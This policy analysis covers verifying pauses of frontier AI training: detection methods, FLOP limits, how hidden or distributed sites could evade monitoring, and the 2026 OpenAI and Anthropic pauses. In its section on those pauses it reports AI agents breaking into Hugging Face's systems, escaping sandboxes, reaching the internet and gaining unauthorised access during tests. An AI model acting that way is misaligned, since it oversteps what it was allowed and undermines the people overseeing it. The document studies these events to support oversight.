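| Declared nuclear material | Yes | Extensive | For laboratories | Mostly goals | Yes | Caught North Korea's false account in 1992 |
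| Undeclared nuclear sites | Sometimes | Limited | Few | No | Yes | Late in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria |
| Missile silos and launchers | Strong for silos, weak for mobile launchers | Extensive for silos | Little published | Little published | No, states inspect each other | Good for silos, mixed for mobile missiles |
| Chemical weapons | Yes, with a sample | Extensive | Regular, for laboratories | For laboratories | Yes, but short of money | Declared stocks destroyed; much missed in Syria |
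| Biological weapons | Ambiguous | Limited | Exercises on alleged use | No | No | Missed the scale of the Soviet programme |
| AI: finding a large site | Yes | Some, against permits | None | One small study, without false alarms | No | None |
| AI: knowing that it trains | Yes | Single chips and simulated sites | None completed | Yes, from the developers | No | None |
| AI: measuring the run | Loosely tied to size | A few chips | One under way, on 16 chips | Rough limits only | No | None |

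On this evidence, finding large sites is the most mature of the three AI tasks, and a government could reasonably rely on it for undisguised sites. The other two are about where seismology was in 1958, with a sound theory but very little data. AI researchers can collect more data by running as many test events as they can pay for.

### Where the analogies fail

A forbidden training run may leave no evidence afterwards unless somebody installed a tamper-proof log or meter beforehand. A nuclear test destroys the bomb and leaves radioactive debris, stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, and environmental samples can reveal enrichment years later. A training run leaves no such residue in a data centre and doesn't use up the chips. They can go back to answering customers' questions, and an inspector who counts them will find every one in place.

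Reusable chips also make a halt easier to reverse. A state can turn its chips back on, whereas one that has burned its nerve agent needs a factory and raw materials to replace it. Monitors therefore have to keep watching the chips for as long as the suspension lasts.

An AI breach can also be over much sooner. Monitors took ten weeks to match radioactivity to North Korea's 2013 nuclear test, which is more than half the length of a large training run. Syria kept weapons hidden from the OPCW for a decade or more, long enough for dozens of runs. Methods that find a violation only afterwards are therefore less useful for AI than for chemical weapons, which inspectors can still destroy once they find them.

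Calibration also goes out of date faster for AI detection. The physics of explosions in rock has not changed since 1958, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical convention's 1997 procedures still largely work. They expect AI inspectors to need continual revisions because AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. A detector that works on an H200 would need new trials on each new chip and with each new training method. The inspectorate would have to compete for people who could run those trials. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior frontier AI engineers' pay at $500,000 to $3 million.

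Some differences favour AI detection. Inspectors cannot put instruments inside every mountain where a state might test a bomb, but they could fit permanent meters to every declared data centre. Harack and colleagues also argue that people underestimate digital verification, pointing out that computers already use cryptography to check one another's identity on the internet. Cryptography therefore has a much longer record than any AI sensor, but it can only help to verify chips that carry the right equipment. For undeclared chips, the closest precedent is the IAEA's search for secret nuclear plants. States have hidden nuclear work for years, sometimes on sites that inspectors were already visiting.

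## Choosing a training limit that can be policed

Negotiators want a training limit low enough to prevent dangerous models and high enough for monitors to catch anyone who breaks it. These aims conflict because smaller runs need fewer chips and satellites reliably find only large sites. Published proposals balance these aims differently, with bans that start anywhere from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP.

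### Four proposals

MIRI's draft treaty sets the lowest limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues, would put all frontier development under a single international body. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on both training and running AI. The table is based on a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten.

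| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Speed banned above | Speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $10^{24}$ FLOP ($10^{23}$ for post-training) | $10^{22}$ FLOP | None | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{19}$ FLOP per second | $10^{17}$ FLOP per second |
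| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{20}$ FLOP per second | $10^{18}$ FLOP per second |

The second row may look firmer than it is, because Al Ramiah and colleagues mention $10^{25}$ as an example of an "initial ceiling" that would trigger closer scrutiny rather than a ban.

*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why its proposed limit is as low as $10^{24}$ FLOP. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody knows a model's capabilities until it exists, whereas a developer can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need either, so MIRI chose a limit well below the frontier, which it acknowledges is still a risk. MIRI says that ease of monitoring favours a higher limit, since 100,000 chips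 on a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips on a run of $10^{24}$, but it gave this little weight.

A low limit affects many more developers. MIRI estimates that a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP costs around a million dollars. According to its draft treaty, between 50 and 100 models had already passed that size by mid-2025, and people could keep using them. Without a suspension, even the number of models above $10^{25}$ FLOP would grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

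The proposals also count computation differently, so the same numerical cap can be stricter under one than under another. Aguirre counts all the computation behind a model's output, including fine-tuning, data preparation and the training of any larger model used to train a smaller one. Under this rule, a developer could not avoid the cap by splitting a run into stages or building each model on the last. But inspectors would have to trace a model's whole history, including any synthetic data.

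### How long a hidden site would need

To find out which of these limits monitors could police, we can rearrange the formula for the size of a run to show how long a hidden site would take to reach each one:

$$t = \frac{L}{N \times P \times u}$$

Here $L$ is the limit in FLOP and $N$ is the number of H100-equivalents, so $P$ is 990 trillion operations a second. The table assumes that utilisation, $u$, is 40 per cent and that the chips never stop. It includes $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok 4, as a stand-in for the frontier. Newer models may have used more.

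| Site size in H100-equivalents | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | $10^{27}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 5 months | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 4 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 40 years | 80 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 2,500 years | 5,000 years |
| **Chips needed to finish in a year** | 80 | 800 | 40,000 | 80,000 |

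In MIRI's draft, 16 H100s would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in two years, not five. The draft assumes 50 per cent utilisation and an 8-bit number format, which H100s process twice as fast as the 16-bit format behind the 990 trillion figure. On those assumptions, every time in the table would fall by 60 per cent, and a site with 10,000 H100s would match the computation used to train Grok 4 in about 19 months.

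Satellites reliably find only sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, so they are almost no help in enforcing a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP. A site of that size could break the limit in about three days, and 80 chips could break it in a year. MIRI's limit depends instead on finding and registering nearly every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which MIRI concedes monitors probably cannot do reliably.

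A limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP is not much better, since a site just too small for satellites to find could break it in about a month. Satellites become useful when the limit is near the frontier. A state that wanted to finish a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP within five months would need about 100,000 chips in one place, ten times the size of the smallest site that satellites reliably find.

The lowest limit that satellites can support depends on how long a violator could keep a site running before some other source exposed it:

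$$L_{\min} = N_d \times P \times u \times T$$

$N_d$ is the detection limit in chips and $T$ is the time available to the violator. With 10,000 chips and one year, $L_{\min}$ is about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or $3.1 \times 10^{26}$ on MIRI's faster assumptions. With two years, both figures double, and the second exceeds Grok 4's total. A longer suspension therefore needs either a higher limit or a better way of finding small sites.

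This calculation assumes that each hidden site works alone. Ten sites of 10,000 chips could together complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about seven and a half months, if the losses from distributed training follow the trend that Epoch found in small experiments. The state would have to hide 100,000 chips, about a tenth of the stock that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for. Policing even a limit near the frontier therefore requires both satellites and a fairly accurate count of chips. Active concealment would make the problem worse.

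A monitoring limit set well below the ban should have inspectors watching a run long before they must decide whether it has broken the ban. This helps because they can estimate a run's size only roughly. All three proposals that have a monitoring limit set it a hundred times below the ban. Satellites could not enforce Aguirre's reporting limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP, but owners of declared sites can report their runs and inspectors can check them.

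Limits on speed are easier to compare with what satellites can detect. *A Narrow Path* proposes a ban at $10^{19}$ FLOP per second, the speed of about 10,100 H100s, which is almost exactly the satellite detection limit. If the ban applies to the capacity of a single site, it is much stricter than the plan's own training limit, because a site just below that speed would need about eight years to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP. Aguirre's ban at $10^{20}$ FLOP per second corresponds to about 101,000 H100s, but it limits how fast a system may compute while producing output, so it does not cap the size of a data centre.

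### How efficiency weakens a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of capability with less computation. If the requirement falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a model that needs $C_0$ FLOP today will need

$$C(y) = \frac{C_0}{g^y}$$

after $y$ years. MIRI's draft cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that $g$ is about 3. MIRI has since said that the recent trend appears to be much faster, without giving a figure. The table therefore also shows a sixfold rate, which is an assumption about how fast "much faster" might be.

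| Years from now | FLOP to match Grok 4, at 3 times a year | Chips for a one-year run | FLOP to match Grok 4, at 6 times a year | Chips for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 40,000 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 40,000 |
| 1 | $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ | 13,000 | $8.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 6,700 |
| 2 | $5.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 4,400 | $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ | 1,100 |
| 3 | $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ | 1,500 | $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 190 |

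The number of chips needed for a one-year run falls below 10,000 after about 15 months at the threefold rate, or nine months at the sixfold rate. From then on, a state could train a model as good as Grok 4 at a site that satellites would probably miss. After three years at the sixfold rate, it would need about 190 chips.

A lower limit would delay the problem. At the threefold rate, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would match today's $5 \times 10^{26}$ after 5.7 years, and a run of $10^{25}$ after 3.6 years. At the sixfold rate, these times fall to 3.5 and 2.2 years. Each tenfold cut in the limit therefore adds about two years at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one, but it would also let a violator use a site a tenth of the size. MIRI expects an agreement to take one to two years to come into force, which would use up much of the delay from one tenfold cut.

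These projections may be too pessimistic about a real suspension. The threefold estimate comes from years when companies could freely test new methods on growing numbers of chips, and a secret project might not know every company's best methods. But progress is uneven. According to the draft, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

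### Lowering the limit or restricting research

The parties can lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. Aguirre would let an international agency do this, though he accepts that computation could eventually become a poor guide to capability, in which case rules based on risk or capability would have to replace the limit. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the limit at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

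Someone also has to know how far to lower the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel use a broad set of capability tests. If a new model reached a given score with less computation than earlier models, the panel would cut the limit, leaving a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. This should work for models that developers submit for testing, but it would miss a method that a violator kept secret. Inspectors could use MIRI's monitored range in a similar way, by checking whether runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP were producing better models than before.

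Even a well-chosen cut to the training limit makes enforcement harder. Clusters that were too small to matter would become large enough for a violation, so a single search for hidden chips when the agreement begins would no longer be enough. The parties could avoid some of this difficulty by registering small clusters from the start, even while the ban applies only to large runs. They would then know where most of those chips were before they needed to restrict them.

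The alternative is to slow the research that makes a lower limit necessary. The research does not have to stop completely. Suppose that efficiency improves in proportion to the pace of research. Research could then continue at up to about 40 per cent of its earlier pace in the threefold case, or 25 per cent in the sixfold case, and a run that matches Grok 4 within a year would still need 10,000 chips after three years. Scher's speculative guess of 1 to 10 per cent is well below both figures. At 10 per cent, the run would still need between 23,000 and 29,000 chips after three years.

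However, restrictions on research are much harder to verify than a ban on large runs. The proportional assumption is also generous, because a few good researchers might produce most of the progress, or AI systems might replace them. Restrictions also affect people who don't intend to train a forbidden model. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because, without research restrictions, the computation needed for a dangerous model could eventually fall to what consumer computers can provide. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's machines or give up the limit, and MIRI thinks such monitoring would be wrong even if it worked.

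The choice depends mainly on how long the suspension is meant to last. For about a year, a limit of a few times $10^{26}$ FLOP is defensible without research restrictions, provided that monitors have a good chip count and the parties consider models trained below that limit safe enough. Over three years or more, the same limit would probably stop protecting against models as capable as today's, and lowering it would require monitors to find sites they cannot reliably find now. A long suspension therefore needs research restrictions, even if they work only partly. Parties that believe today's models are already close to dangerous cannot use the higher limit even for a year. They would need something like MIRI's $10^{24}$ FLOP, and would have to accept that for now they could enforce it well only at declared sites.

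## What outsiders could check in the company pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some of their AI training to repair their safeguards, not to reassure a rival. Outsiders could confirm almost none of what the companies said they had done, even though conditions for verification were favorable, since both companies are well known and chose to announce their pauses. Nobody has shown that either company broke its word. No state has yet had to prove that it is keeping a similar suspension.

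### OpenAI in August

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused research cluster jobs that let its most advanced models run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed these jobs one by one and let some restart under tighter controls.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed this on 18 August, after the two weeks were over, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI gave no start or end date, so even an outsider with perfect satellite images would not have known which days to look at. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the pause as covering "certain frontier training", including some for Astra, the model it was about to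 release. That could be broader or narrower than the first description. OpenAI did not say in either account that it had stopped pre-training.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models were behaving as intended, and it restarted the large run once new security requirements were in place. OpenAI wrote those requirements and decided for itself when it had met them. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued in the meantime, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

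The closest thing to outside confirmation is in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), in which a White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay to Astra. The official's statement confirms that OpenAI gave notice, but not that any chips stopped training.

### OpenAI in September

On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The words "with tool-use" may apply only to inference, in which case all training of those models stopped. If they also apply to training, pre-training could have continued, because models do not use tools during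 pre-training.

This time OpenAI set a more specific condition for resuming. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap, then do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. It also said it would not resume training the model involved. But OpenAI gave the Associated Press a looser condition, promising to resume only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

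OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought the pause was still in force.

The length of OpenAI's pause is also uncertain. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's count of 11 days, which must start from the incident on 20 September. But OpenAI stopped only the affected run at first, and announced the wider pause on 25 September. If the wider pause took effect that day, it lasted six days. OpenAI described the resumed work as reinforcement learning and internal inference. This fits the narrower reading of the September announcement, so pre-training may never have stopped.

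In the red-teaming, OpenAI's test agents escaped from their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), moved between systems and reached the internet. The company says it fixed the weaknesses they used. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI risk, had found other vulnerabilities in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified this.

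### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic reported on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside cybersecurity tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said the company had paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. For several weeks it had also paused "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises.

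By the end of August, both kinds of evaluation and most reinforcement learning were running again. Some environments were still waiting for human review, and others for a better classifier, a program that spots and blocks escape attempts. These conditions are clearer than OpenAI's were in August. Outside testers also had to commit to using sealed sandboxes, stating in each prompt what was off limits, and monitoring the model continuously.

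External testers could confirm that their own evaluations had stopped, but no one outside the companies could directly observe any other part of these pauses. Anthropic did not publish a list of the environments it had paused or the dates of the pauses.

The same post describes a month-long "freeze" in April, when Anthropic froze changes to its training environments while it repaired them. Such words can be misleading, because freezing these changes is different from stopping training.

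Nothing required either company to pause or stay paused. Anthropic had promised to stop training powerful models if it could no longer control them, but Axios reports that it rolled back this promise in February.

| Pause | What stopped | What could continue | Condition for resuming | When the public learned | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Work outside that description | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | 18 August, after it ended | Nothing directly |
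| OpenAI, until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs, other research, products | New safety and security requirements | 18 August, while it was in force | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI, until 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Less capable models, possibly pre-training | Gap closed, more red-teaming | Start on 25 September, end on 23 October | Nothing directly |
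| Anthropic, cyber evaluations | Tests of unreleased models | Other evaluations | New rules for testers | 31 August, after they resumed | Outside testers knew they had stopped |
| Anthropic, several weeks | Higher-risk training environments | Other reinforcement learning | Classifier or manual review | 31 August, when most had resumed | Nothing directly |

### Why a busy site shows so little

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 AI chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Pausing part of the work at a site that large may cause no visible change.

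If the paused work used a fifth of a site's chips, and idle chips draw a third of their normal power, the pause would cut the site's power consumption by about 13 per cent. Data centres rarely run at full capacity, so an outsider could not tell this drop from an ordinary quiet week or a failed run.

Even that drop in power use appears only if the chips are idle, and a company has good reason to use them for other work. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety during the August pause. Its new monitoring requires extra computation equal to about 20 per cent of the inference being monitored. The teams of agents attacking its sandboxes in September also needed chips. Since reinforcement learning is mostly inference, replacing it with customer requests or safety tests might barely change the site's power use.

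Workload sensors would not have confirmed the pause either. In late August OpenAI's own rules still allowed smaller training runs, so a sensor that correctly detected training would not have shown whether the large run had stopped. To confirm that one run has stopped while others continue, someone has to see the company's records.

An evaluator could start by recording a hash of the run's latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) on the day the pause begins. If the run later resumes from the same file, it probably did not advance during the pause. To check that nobody trained a copy elsewhere, the evaluator would also need a complete list of jobs on every cluster the company uses, including rented ones. Cloud companies could partly check the list for the rented clusters, because they know how much computing their customer used, though not necessarily for what.

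### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, starting with embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside an AI company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to match Anthropic and give evaluators "employee-like access". Evaluators with that access could plausibly confirm a halt, much as inspectors could under the whole-laboratory proposal, if they could see all the computing records and publish their findings.

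Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

METR is a more independent choice of verifier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic lists computing and training information among the things it cannot share publicly, and that information would show whether a run had stopped. METR might be able to see it and publish only its conclusion. Readers would then have to trust METR, which is much better than having to trust Anthropic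 alone. However, METR's announced task is to assess risk, not to certify pauses.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, more than six weeks after its September pause ended. One of them, METR, will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR sample the run's checkpoints, outputs and monitoring records. Of the four assessors' access, METR's is the most useful for confirming a halt, but it covers only one run.

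Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research, 2026). They can publish what OpenAI employees tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they are allowed to say so.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's tests of model behavior for six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A model whose training is on hold will often be one of these, so Transluce might be unable to publish what it finds about that model. It can still report to the safety committee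 of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training runs. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's promise, and Transluce's description of its own access supports that criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not pre-approved, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

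Staff may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, an engineer who knew that a supposedly paused run was still going would now have more reason to say nothing.

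Evaluators also need enough time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site in total and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them described the agents' work as often wrong or missing key details. Showing that no forbidden run exists on any cluster would take more work.

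### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC reports that questions about auditors' funding, access and reporting remained open. OpenAI has since said that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. It seems a company could therefore comply by hiring auditors who never see its training records.

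| Arrangement | Access | Has it begun? | Could it confirm a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Details unsettled when announced | Announced in September | Unclear |
| METR at Anthropic | "Employee-like" | Yes, by 15 October | Probably, with full computing records |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples from the largest reinforcement learning run | Announced 16 November | Partly, for that run |
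| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff | Announced 16 November | Only if the halt fell within its assigned work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, tests and transcripts | Due in early December | Not publicly, for an internal model |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals and training runs | Announced 16 November | Perhaps to OpenAI's own staff |
| White House accord | Left to each company | Signed 29 September | Not by itself |

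Public authorities may be able to demand more information. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that decisions about resuming training fall under commitments OpenAI made to state attorneys general when it restructured. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. A court could order OpenAI to hand over training records, but the records would arrive long after the pauses had ended.

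### Reading a pause announcement

Seven questions help to judge an announced pause, whether it comes from a company or, under a future agreement, from a state.

1. Which models, phases of training and sites does it cover? Phrases such as "certain training" and "most capable models" leave the choice to the company.
2. When did it start and end? An announcement made afterwards gives nobody a chance to watch.
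3. What can the same chips do in the meantime? The more they can do, the less anyone can learn from outside.
4. What has to happen before work resumes, and who decides that it has happened?
5. Will the company announce the restart on the day?
6. Has an outsider seen records for all the company's computing, or only for the run it chose to show?
7. Can that outsider publish a finding that the pause was incomplete, even if it concerns an unreleased model?

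## Adding restrictions as verification improves

No two states have yet tried a staged suspension of AI training, so nobody knows which order of stages works best. Published plans start in three different ways: MIRI's with declarations, an emergency plan from September 2026 with a hasty halt at a few large data centres, and the hardwired pause with measures in chip factories. The plans differ mainly in what the parties would do before anyone can reliably check what a declared data centre is computing.

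### Declarations, then a ban

An appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, sets out six stages as a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". The United States and China first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. They then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the location of data centres, and warn each other before training runs above an agreed size. In the third stage they negotiate the ban and test ways to check what chips are doing, and in the fourth the ban takes effect. In the last two stages, the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then builds it.

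This sequence requires little of either government at the start. The two countries already have a 2024 agreement restricting AI control over nuclear weapons, and each could check some of the other's declarations before giving anything up.

But training continues through the first three stages, and MIRI gives no dates for them. Suppose they took three years and training became three times more efficient each year. A state could then match Grok 4 in a year with about 1,500 chips instead of 40,000, so the ban would be much harder to police by the time it began. The parties could also stop after the second stage, because declarations are easy to make and nothing obliges them to go further, a flaw the 1963 test ban shared.

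Under MIRI's draft, authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of the ban, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and those above 16 within two years. Each deadline is close to the time a cluster of that size would need to reach the draft's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP. On MIRI's assumptions, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days, 100 would take 117 days, and 16 two years.

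But the match holds only for the smallest clusters in each group. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would reach the limit in a little over two days, while its owner could escape monitoring until day 10. MIRI therefore wants governments to be monitoring the location of every cluster of more than 1,000 H100s before the agreement takes effect.

### A hasty halt

The emergency plan skips most of this preparation and goes straight to an interim deal meant to last about three months. The deal's strict rules would first apply to the few data centres large enough to train a model that could automate AI research. Monitors would rely on spies, satellites and other methods that governments already trust.

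The evidence that these methods work is fairly good for very large sites, which are hard to hide and easy to inspect. But the interim deal would leave out smaller sites and most research on algorithms, and both sides could keep buying chips. It could also stall when the three months ended. Lucid's test of monitoring equipment on just 16 chips is scheduled to take 18 months, so negotiators might have to renew the deal with much the same tools they had at the start.

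The argument for going ahead anyway is that fewer than 100 people now work full time on verifying frontier AI, and a crisis would bring in far more money and talent. More engineers could build equipment faster and run trials at many sites at once, but they would still need access to those sites, and adversarial testing would still take time.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a plan for slowing American companies, similarly suggests first stopping improvements to frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to spend all their computing on inference for outside customers. Auditors could compare each site's work with customers' bills, although a company might disguise its own research as a customer's. The stop would last only until the government had rules under which training could resume.

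### Chips first

More than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed the hardwired pause in early October. It mainly targets the production of training-capable chips, but frontier training would also have to stop at the beginning. Monitors would therefore need to find and check the existing chips while factories prepared the inference-only ones.

The evidence is strongest for the control on production. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider a halt feasible because the supply chain depends on so few companies. In his interview with Nautilus, Fithian said that China had come closest to building the whole supply chain at home but still needed foreign components. He conceded that a superpower that refused to join could probably build its own supply chain eventually, but said that other countries could slow it down.

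For existing chips, he relied on the scale of training runs and on tax records. OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train Astra, and businesses report expensive computers to the tax authorities because they lose large deductions if they don't. Tax records are a good way to find private owners, but not a government hiding its own chips, since it has no deduction to lose.

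A pause would also make some inference-only chips more attractive to buyers. Manufacturers can already build a model's parameters into a chip, but the chip loses much of its value when a better model appears. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday expect demand for these chips to grow if new frontier models stop appearing (*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an opinion article that Mint published in English).

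They also warn that governments might lose patience or that the chip census might miss too much. If no competitor may train a new model, developers of approved models could become monopolists, and would then have a commercial reason to prolong the pause after its safety purpose had ended.

The proposed ten-year duration is the least secure part of the plan. If training became three times more efficient every year, the computation needed to match Grok 4 would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in a decade, and a single H100 could then train an equivalent model in less than a year. A pause would slow that trend, but according to the proposal, how long it could last depends on how quickly training efficiency improves. A limit on chips is unlikely to last ten years without some restriction on research.

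### Does verification have to come first?

Fithian and Holliday assume that each state will pause only if it can verify that the other is pausing. Fithian says the verification tools are still being developed and will take time to become reliable. AI Frontiers disagrees that verification will take this long, because the whole-lab inspections it proposes would use monitoring systems that companies already have.

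Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, goes further and calls for the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. Lifland was replying to a 30 November essay in which Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

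The risk of pausing first depends on how long the American lead would last. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also puts China six to seven months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow American advances. Catching up after a halt should therefore take longer than six months. In Gan's illustrative model, it takes twelve.

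On these figures, an unverified three-month halt would use up between a quarter and a half of the time China needs to catch up. The United States could take that risk, but a year-long halt would probably use up all of that time. Slowing down alone could also raise the worldwide chance of a catastrophe. In Gan's model, some domestic rules have this effect if the follower keeps racing, even though they reduce the leader's own chance of causing one.

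China trails the United States in AI and would fall further behind if it stopped training while the United States secretly continued. It therefore has more reason to demand verification at the start. The United States could respond by opening its own largest data centres to inspection first.

A short, crude halt can therefore begin before sophisticated verification is available, but a long suspension or one with detailed exceptions has to wait for it, because each side could lose too much by trusting the other. People who want to negotiate first and people who want better verification tools first are partly arguing about different stages.

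### Talks and verification research in December 2026

The United States and China have no agreement in force to suspend training. According to Nautilus, both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, and on 1 December Lifland still described an international slowdown as something to negotiate. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the hardwired pause.

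*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, so public opinion is not an obvious obstacle to a slowdown in America. But people who support slower development might still object to Chinese inspectors in American laboratories.

Verification research has begun on a small scale. The pilots by Lucid, Amodo and the UK AI Security Institute are useful, but none amounts to a government programme to equip an inspectorate. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* asks the US government to accelerate verification technology, even though its authors are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. Their reasoning is sound, because better tools would give governments a choice they don't have now.

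Starting early is valuable because the lead times are long. By Ansari's estimate, work on secure on-chip metering that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. That would be in time for Plan A's pause in 2035, but an earlier suspension would have to rely on inspectors, limits on links, and sensors outside the chip.

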